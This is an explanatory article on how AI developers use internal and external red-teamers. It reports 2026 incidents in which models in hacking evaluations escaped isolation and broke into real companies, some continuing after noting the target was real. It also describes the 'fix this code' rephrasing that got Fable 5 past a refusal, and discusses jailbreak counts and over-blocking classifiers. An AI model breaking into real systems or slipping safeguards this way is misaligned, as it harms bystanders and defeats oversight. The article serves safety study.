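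The bank with the refund agent has fewer choices, because it rents its model from another company and probably can't get a version without safeguards. It can let all its testers attack a copy of the complete agent before launch. After launch, two or three of them could repeat the most serious attacks on the live service, using test accounts, to see whether the bank's fraud staff notice.

The best form of access to the model depends on the tester. OpenAI has given some testers access through an API, which lets them run many attacks automatically but might be useless to a debt adviser. It has given others the ordinary product, which shows them what customers will see. It has also used feedback pages that display several replies side by side, though a security tester would find these too slow.

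The agreement should specify the model version, the testing dates and the format of the report. OpenAI usually asks each tester for the full exchange, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it. An engineer who disagrees with the rating can then check the tester's reasoning.

### How tests reached real companies in 2026

Models without safeguards are useful to testers, but they endanger other people if they get out of the test. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that this had happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run with Irregular, the security company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of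 what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Irregular had given one fictional target the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke in. It extracted login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

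In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 old test runs after learning of a breach at OpenAI. By the time of its announcement, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that one of its models had also broken into a real website with the same name as its fictional target, and had found and used login details for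 it. Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August. In September, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google had been the last to disclose.

Irregular has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company said its engineers normally check that a made-up name doesn't belong to a real business but missed this little-known domain. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. A client that wants results in two days leaves little time to check the network or read the logs, though the company did not blame the deadline.

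AISI, the British government's institute, had a different problem in the same month. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its instructions listed the networks that the models could attack, but did not explain how they could use the rest of the internet. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events outside the intended limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. That model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and signed up for outside services. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

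Keeping such tests in-house can also lead to a breach, as the one that prompted Anthropic's review came from OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI's models were supposed to be in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

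The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. It has since conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

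| | Irregular's tests | AISI's tests | OpenAI's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Blocked, until models found a way out |
| Main lapse | Nobody confirmed that the network was closed | The instructions set no limits on using the internet | Staff did not stop the evaluation after early warnings |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, up to three months later | AISI, within three days | An OpenAI team, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack |

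A developer can't make a dangerous test safe just by choosing who runs it. OpenAI's employees had inside knowledge that an outside contractor often lacks, and they saw the problem early, but they still failed to prevent the breach. Irregular's specialists, who built test environments for a living, left one open.

Experts disagree about how hard the problem is. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told The Indian Express that AI testing is "like Marie Curie handling radium with her bare hands". Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, at least for now. Its own case supports that view, because someone could have found the open connection before the test. The Hugging Face case is more worrying because no checklist would have included a flaw that nobody knew about, although someone could still have stopped that evaluation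 in May or June.

### Who sets the limits and who can stop a test

The word "misunderstanding" suggests that Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas of how the test would work. A contract can prevent this by giving each task to a named person and requiring someone at the other organisation to check it.

The developer should set which systems the test may touch and what the tester may do to them. It also decides whether to hand over a model without safeguards, so it should answer to any outsider the model harms. Anthropic took roughly this position when it said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone. Whoever runs the test environment should be responsible for isolating it. That was the contractor in Irregular's tests and an internal team in OpenAI's own tests. In both cases, someone outside the team that runs the environment should try to reach the internet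 from inside it before the test starts, and sign a record of the result.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should verify the model's isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, after telling it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another one. Limits should be phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because telling a model that it has no access can cause problems if that is false.

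These practices directly address the failures of that summer, but they are new, and Anthropic has published no results showing how often they prevent a breach.

Any tester, engineer or monitor working for the developer or for the people running the environment should be able to halt a run without asking permission. Restarting should require both sides to agree. Someone with the authority to halt a run has to be on call whenever models are running. For a test inside one company, the decision to restart should involve a manager outside the team that wants the results. OpenAI's two early alerts show why it is risky to let an evaluation continue while people investigate.

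Stopping tests automatically will interrupt many harmless ones. Irregular reports that breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that its logs are full of attacks the models were supposed to make. Suppose a monitor catches every breach but also wrongly flags 1 percent of safe runs. In 10,000 runs with one breach, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. Repeating 100 simulations is much better than attacking a stranger's database, but the timetable has to allow for the repeats. A contractor who gets 48 hours and no extension will be tempted to turn the monitor off.

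The contract should also set a deadline for telling victims. Anthropic identified its three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday. An attacker who found the same weaknesses could have used them over the weekend. A 24-hour limit that includes weekends would be reasonable, even if the first message contains only a notice that something went wrong and a number to call.

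### Withholding details and withholding results

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) have legitimate uses. They keep a competitor from learning about an unreleased product, protect organisations that a test has harmed, and stop a working attack from circulating before anyone has fixed the flaw.

But NDAs also hide much of the work from outsiders. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice as "often rendered opaque by non-disclosure agreements". Its authors include Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming at OpenAI, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

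Most of the conflict disappears if the agreement separates the dangerous detail from the result. Suppose a chemist gets a model to give useful help with a poison in 12 of 40 attempts. The wording of the requests and the model's answers should stay secret. The developer can still publish the success rate, the version tested, the chemist's field and whether a later version resisted the same requests. These facts would show readers that the danger was real without helping a poisoner much. Ahmad and colleagues list similar facts that a developer might disclose, including when the test took place, who took part and examples that influenced the developer's decisions.

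Anthropic's disclosure in July came close to this standard. It withheld the names of the affected organisations and most of the transcripts, but published the number of runs it had reviewed, the number of incidents and what each model had done. Irregular was less open. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson, asked whether the problem had affected clients beyond those already known, said the company could not "go into further details". Irregular later published its own account, which gave no total number of incidents. Security experts criticised the account for leaving key questions open, The Record reported in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

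Irregular timed its account to follow its customers' announcements. There are so few large AI developers that even a total could have led people to guess which one had not yet spoken. That would justify withholding the total for a few weeks, but not omitting it. The omission matters because the two companies' accounts are hard to reconcile. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. An outsider can't tell whether the companies are counting differently or one of them is wrong.

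A fair agreement would let the tester publish the main result by a fixed date. The developer could remove only the kinds of detail named in advance, such as working attacks, personal data and trade secrets, and would have to mark each removal. If the two sides disagreed about a passage, someone both had chosen beforehand would decide. When several clients share a contractor, every contract should let the contractor warn the other clients immediately and publish a total without naming anyone.

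Employees probably can't get the same right to publish, because their whole job involves confidential information. Their employer can instead publish a summary of each major test and let the red team attach a short dissent. The agreement should state that both employees and outsiders may still speak to a regulator, a lawyer or a therapist, and may discuss their working conditions. Gillespie and colleagues note that NDAs have historically kept workers from speaking up about those conditions.

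### The commercial value of early access

An NDA stops testers from telling others about a new model but does little to stop them from using what they know, which is the source of the unfair advantage that Ahmad and colleagues warn about. In the seven months before GPT-4's release, a tester who had founded a small software company could have learned that the model would soon do for free what the company planned to sell, and changed the plan. A tester who worked as a university researcher could have had experiments designed and a paper half written by release day, when rivals were just getting access.

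A developer can forbid testers from using the model for their own products or research before its release, and check the usage records for signs that they have. It can also ban them from trading shares in companies that the launch is likely to affect. Testers will still remember what they saw, so if one has a directly competing business, the only reliable remedy is to wait until the release and invite them to test the public version.

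These restrictions also reduce what the tester gains. Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies often reward outside experts with prestige, free use of the model or job prospects instead of money. A developer that takes away the benefits of early access should expect to pay a proper fee.

### Psychological harm and what might prevent it

A red-teamer who tests for abuse has to ask for disturbing things and read the answers. Gillespie and colleagues describe testers who play a harasser, a sex trafficker or a terrorist, work out how that person would misuse the system, and judge how harmful the reply is. Some study hate groups or child exploitation beforehand to make their requests realistic.

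The nearest well-studied job to red-teaming is content moderation, which involves removing harmful posts from social media. Moderators have reported mental health problems that lasted long after they stopped, including documented cases of post-traumatic stress disorder. Red-teamers may face added strain because they help create the harmful material. Gillespie and colleagues connect this with "moral injury", the distress people feel when they act against their own moral code. They compare it to the loss of identity sometimes seen in undercover police officers, who also break rules for a good purpose.

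Valen Tagliabue, the jailbreaker with a background in psychology, has spoken publicly about the distress the work caused him. His account suggests that neither skill nor knowledge of psychology fully protects a tester, though it can't show how common such distress is.

Few studies directly examine how red-teaming affects testers psychologically, as Gillespie and colleagues stress, but they cite one in which red-teamers, moderators and people who label data faced similar psychological challenges. The comparison with moderators could overstate the danger for many testers, since moderators often see real victims, while a person looking for hidden instructions in invoices may never read anything upsetting. It could also understate the danger for testers who spend weeks imagining how to groom a child. A developer should therefore assess the risk of each assignment separately.

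The harm may be greatest for the people best able to recognise it. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. A developer that recruits someone because they will notice abuse of their own community is asking that person to provoke it repeatedly. Testers should be able to refuse a topic without losing pay or future work, and the developer should ask them privately, before the job starts, which topics they want to avoid.

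Organisers have proposed or used many protections, including warnings about the material, regular breaks, a choice of topics and checks on testers' mood. Ahmad and colleagues add mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Gillespie and colleagues think contact with others who do the same work may be among the most effective forms of help. This is hard to arrange for a freelancer who works alone and has signed an NDA, so a developer should set up a group where its testers can talk freely with each other.

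Each of these protections can fail. Employees may avoid a company therapist if they fear for their jobs or have strict targets. Mood checks can turn into surveillance, and an employer may prefer not to measure distress if the results could be used in a lawsuit. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event pointed out that nobody had used the therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help but not ask for it because they are embarrassed or don't realise they need it.

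Gillespie and colleagues cite no trial of any of these measures on red-teamers, and they call for rigorous studies of which ones work. They also warn that automating attacks, which could spare people some of the reading, may draw money and attention away from those who still have to do it.

For now, the case for these protections rests on common sense and the experience of moderators. Most of them are cheap. Limiting a tester to four hours of disturbing material a day would spread a 40-hour assignment over two working weeks instead of one, without adding paid hours. The developer should also offer counselling during the contract and for several months afterwards, through an outside provider that doesn't tell the developer who uses it. An anonymous survey at the start, at the end and three months later would cost little more and would begin to supply the missing evidence.

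## Comparing what internal and external testers find

Good terms and a second team both cost money, so a developer needs to know whether outsiders find flaws that its employees miss. A fair experiment would give both groups the same model version, hours, tools and instructions, then compare the flaws they found. No developer appears to have published such an experiment. The nearest substitute is a system card that reports what several teams found in one model, usually under different conditions.

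### Teams that tested the same model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company released on 9 June 2026, is unusually useful for comparing what internal and external testers find. The two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards, including filters called classifiers that passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it.

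Anthropic wrote a set of hacking tasks, such as building ransomware or exploiting a software vulnerability. Most of the teams in the table tried to get past the cyber safeguards and complete some of these tasks.

| Tester | Time or attempts | Target and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns a task | Fable 5; could rewind after a block | Completed 5% of short tasks |
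| AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Final Fable 5 safeguards | A jailbreak for single questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable complete one |
| Gray Swan's public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards; no API, no rewinding | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Gray Swan's private bounty | 2,000 submissions | Fable 5; no API, no rewinding | None |
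| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one method, about five on another | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | An attack on Firefox and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | None on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Not stated | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Uneven blocking of borderline requests, but no completed task |
| Unnamed partner | Not stated; 30 public jailbreaks | Final Fable 5 safeguards | No harmful replies to single questions |

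Outside testers found problems that the automated attacker had missed. Anthropic didn't regard the attacker's 5 percent as a significant weakness, partly because some of the tasks were so simple. AISI's testers then needed only a few hours to get answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Trajectory Labs got a working attack on a real browser. But this compares people with software as much as it compares outsiders with employees. Anthropic's staff also attacked the safeguards by hand, but the company doesn't report those results separately.

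The external testers' results also differed from each other. AISI and the unnamed partner both tested the final safeguards, and both tried single questions. The partner's 30 public jailbreaks all failed, while AISI developed a jailbreak that worked. If Anthropic had hired only the partner, it might have concluded that such attacks no longer succeeded.

External testers mostly agreed with Anthropic about what Mythos 5 could do. A panel from the consulting firm Deloitte reached conclusions about biological weapons similar to those of Anthropic's other experts, and METR's tests were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model could not yet replace the company's researchers.

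AISI found less improvement in Mythos 5's hacking ability than Anthropic did. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 beat its predecessor, Mythos Preview, sometimes by a wide margin. It wrote a working exploit for Firefox in 88.4 percent of trials, compared with 70.8 percent for Mythos Preview. AISI found the two models about equal overall. In its simulation of an industrial control system, Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but Mythos 5 never succeeded. Someone who read only Anthropic's results would not have expected the newer model to do worse on any test. However, AISI tested early versions, so later training may explain some of the difference.

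Employees sometimes report the more serious result. OpenAI's own findings on hacking by GPT-6 Astra were more serious than Irregular's. On 28 September 2026, after OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Internal and external testers each added findings, but these cases can't show that employment explains the differences, because the teams' skills, methods and model versions also differed.

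### Why raw counts mislead

The number of jailbreaks a team finds depends heavily on how long it looks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* gives similar figures from the institute's work. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, and his team eventually broke every system it tested. A tester who spent two hours on each of two such models would report a jailbreak for one and none for the other, although both could be broken.

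A failure to find jailbreaks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many hours the testers spent. If testers succeed at a steady rate, on average once every *m* hours, the chance that they find nothing in *T* hours is e^(−T/m), which falls to 5 percent when *T* is about three times *m*. By that standard, 10a Labs' 20 hours without a success rule out only jailbreaks that take such testers less than about 7 hours on average. The bounty's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak rule out only one that takes less than about 330 hours on average, and ten people could work that many hours in a week.

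Even that calculation is generous, because it treats the bounty's entrants as equal to real attackers. Unlike real attackers, entrants couldn't automate their attacks through an API or go back a step after a block. The 1,000 hours is also an estimate, which Anthropic inferred from about 100,000 attempts, or 36 seconds per attempt.

Testers may also count different things. Hall (2026), of the bounty firm 0DIN, reports that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Despite seeming to conflict, this and the unnamed partner's clean result could both be right if the testers tried different methods or counted success on different subjects. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses another unit, testing four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. If one method drew out 1,000 harmful replies, 0DIN would count one jailbreak,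 while counting replies would give 1,000 failures.

Comparisons are more useful when the same tester examines every model. Hall's firm, 0DIN, found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, which suggests progress. But 0DIN has a commercial interest in such tests because it sells a scanner that runs them, and 11 is a minimum because the firm lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing.

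### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 went offline on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, after the US government acted on a finding by outside researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had reported at launch that an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, and that AISI had made progress towards one. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* attributed the 1,000 hours to internal and external teams together, but the figure covered only the public bounty, whose entrants had attacked Opus 4.8 protected by similar safeguards. Anthropic claimed "thousands of hours in total" for all the teams combined, including the US government's, but gave no breakdown.

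Researchers at Amazon used a much simpler method than most jailbreaks. Katie Moussouris, who read their paper, described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

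A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use a repair request to look for weaknesses. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the finding reached the White House partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. He adds that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first contacted Anthropic.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees because it used export controls, which treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no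 specific details of the security concern.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fortune (2026) reported that he also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had promised, among other things, to give government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards.

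Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that had imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

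### Whether Amazon had found anything dangerous

Moussouris thought Amazon's researchers had shown ordinary defensive work. Defenders need to find bugs, fix them and test the fixes, and she argued that removing this ability from Fable 5 would make the model worse at defence. She also doubted that the controls would slow attackers, who could use foreign models or models that anyone can download.

Anthropic's tests support part of her argument. The company reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against the restrictions.

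The government's case comes mostly from unnamed officials, who worried that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also claimed that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company replied that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

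Fox Business also reported a much more serious claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If true, this would have been a strong reason to act quickly, but the article gives no technical evidence, and both Moussouris and Anthropic describe something far more limited.

Moussouris's account is more persuasive because she put her name to a specific description that Amazon or the government could correct. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper privately, so her review wasn't fully independent. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so the signatures on the letter show what the profession thought of the controls but can't confirm what the researchers had done. An unnamed official reportedly objected that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address her technical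 argument.

The government could make a better argument from the design of Amazon's experiment. Because the experiment used known and planted flaws, it can't show what "fix this code" would find in software nobody had examined. If the request let Fable 5 find flaws that other models miss, it would help attackers, even though a defender might type the same words. The retests Anthropic describes cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Trying the request on harder flaws that weaker models had already failed to find would have addressed the disagreement more directly than either side's statements.

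It is also unclear whether earlier testers had missed anything. Anthropic had asked them to complete offensive tasks, so someone who got Fable 5 to repair a file would probably not have reported it as a success. AISI had already found a jailbreak for questions about discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had published that result on launch day. The difference may therefore have come more from what Anthropic asked the testers to look for than from who employed them.

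By September Anthropic had moved closer to Moussouris's position. It wrote that the next version, Fable 5.1, would let users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

### Judging how serious a flaw is

Everyone involved accepted that Fable 5 had refused one request and answered a similar one, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. A skilled jailbreaker can show that a safeguard fails, but judging the consequences requires knowing what attackers can already do with other tools, so it may need different people.

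After the dispute, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for this judgement, which Anthropic calls Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, scoring stops and the level is 0.

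The same behaviour can therefore get different scores at different times. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same discovery would score 0 today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

Amazon's finding shows how much a rating depends on the rule about existing tools. The "Fix this code" trick would score high for ease of use and ease of discovery, but if Anthropic is right that weaker models can do the same work, the rule would put it at level 0. An official who cares most about how easily an adversary could repeat the trick might reasonably want a different rule.

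The rule makes sense, since blocking one product achieves little when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic proposed the rule just after a dispute that the company would have won under it. A developer should let someone who neither built the model nor found the flaw apply such a scale, and should publish the reasons for the score.

### Amazon's commercial ties to Anthropic

Amazon was an outside company with close ties to Anthropic. Its cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models, and it had invested billions of dollars in the company by the end of 2024. It also belonged to Project Glasswing, the group of partners that get Anthropic's strongest models for defensive security work. This may explain how its researchers could compare Fable 5 with Mythos when most outsiders could not.

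These ties gave Amazon conflicting incentives. It stood to lose sales when Fable 5 became unavailable, which makes it less likely that its researchers exaggerated the finding for profit. But Amazon also develops competing models, and its cloud customers could blame it for an attack that used a model it had sold them. An Amazon spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks, and that it does not share details of those discussions.

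None of this shows that Amazon had a bad motive, and a flaw is equally real whoever reports it. The ties matter more for judging severity, because a company's interests can influence how it describes a flaw. They also explain why Amazon's warning had so much influence. A student with the same three-word request would have sent it to a reporting address and probably could not have reached the White House by phone.

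### Estimating how many flaws remain

Comparing the internal and external teams' lists of flaws can show roughly how many flaws both have missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch and counts how many have marks. If few do, the lake must hold many more fish than the biologist has caught.

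Suppose two teams test the bank's refund agent separately. The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The bank now knows of 58 flaws (40 + 30 − 12). The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the flaws, then its 40 flaws imply a total of 100:

total ≈ (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) ÷ shared flaws = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

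About 42 flaws would remain undiscovered. If the teams had found 24 flaws in common instead of 12, the bank would know of 46 and the estimated total would be 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50, leaving about four undiscovered. These estimates are rough because the samples are small. A standard correction for this puts the first estimate of the total at about 97, with a 95 percent range from roughly 65 to 129.

The method requires the system to stay the same during both tests, because a repair or a model update changes the number of flaws. It also requires someone to recognise when two reports describe the same flaw, even if the attacks are worded differently. If the bank counted such a pair as two flaws, it would find too little overlap and overestimate the total.

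The hardest assumption to meet is that one team finding a flaw doesn't affect the other team's chance of finding it. This fails if the teams share notes. It also fails when some flaws are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, which is nearly always the case.

Teams that think alike can make a system look much more thoroughly tested than it is. Suppose the agent has 100 flaws, but both teams learned from the same public jailbreaks and would never look for 50 of them. Among the other 50, the first team finds 40 and the second finds 30. Because both teams search only those 50, they would share about 24 by chance alone (40 × 30 ÷ 50). From this large overlap, the formula estimates a total of 50 flaws, so the bank believes it has found 46 of 50 when it has found 46 of 100.

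The formula can also overestimate the number of flaws. A security team and a group of fraud specialists may have only three flaws in common because they look for different things, and the formula would then give an estimate of 400 (40 × 30 ÷ 3). The bank should therefore use the method only for teams with the same assignment, and treat a low estimate as a minimum.

Even so, the comparison is cheap if the bank is already paying for both teams. It could give its own security staff and the hired firm identical copies of the agent for the same week, and keep them from sharing findings until both had submitted their lists. Someone from neither team would then match the flaws on the two lists and note which ones could cost customers money, because the formula gives a rude reply and a stolen refund equal weight.

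According to Anthropic's account of its cyber tests, the company gave several outside firms the same example tasks. The account does not cover how far the teams' findings overlapped. Shared tasks make results easier to compare, but they also encourage everyone to look in the same places, which is another reason to leave each team some hours with no assigned target.

### Questions to ask about an "externally red-teamed" model

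The card for Fable 5 offers far more than a claim that outsiders tested the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a review of how well the card supports its claims, which compared its transparency and verifiability with those of earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. A reader without time for such a review can learn a good deal from six questions, which the table applies to the cyber tests of Fable 5.

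| Question | What a useful answer includes | Anthropic's answer for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested it? | Names, relevant skills and the instructions they received | It named most of the organisations, but not one partner |
| How long did they spend? | Hours for each team, and how the developer counted them | It gave times for some teams, and an estimate for the public bounty |
| What access did they have? | The exact version, its safeguards and any limits on tools | It explained that many testers attacked a modified Opus 4.8 |
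| Who paid them? | Fees, prizes, investments and hopes of further work | It described the bounties, but gave no fees for the firms |
| What may they publish? | The right to release results, including unfavourable ones | It printed AISI's findings in the institute's words, but gave no publication terms for the firms |
| What changed as a result? | Each serious finding, the repair and a repeat of the attack | It described a new classifier after Amazon's report, but no specific repair for each earlier finding |
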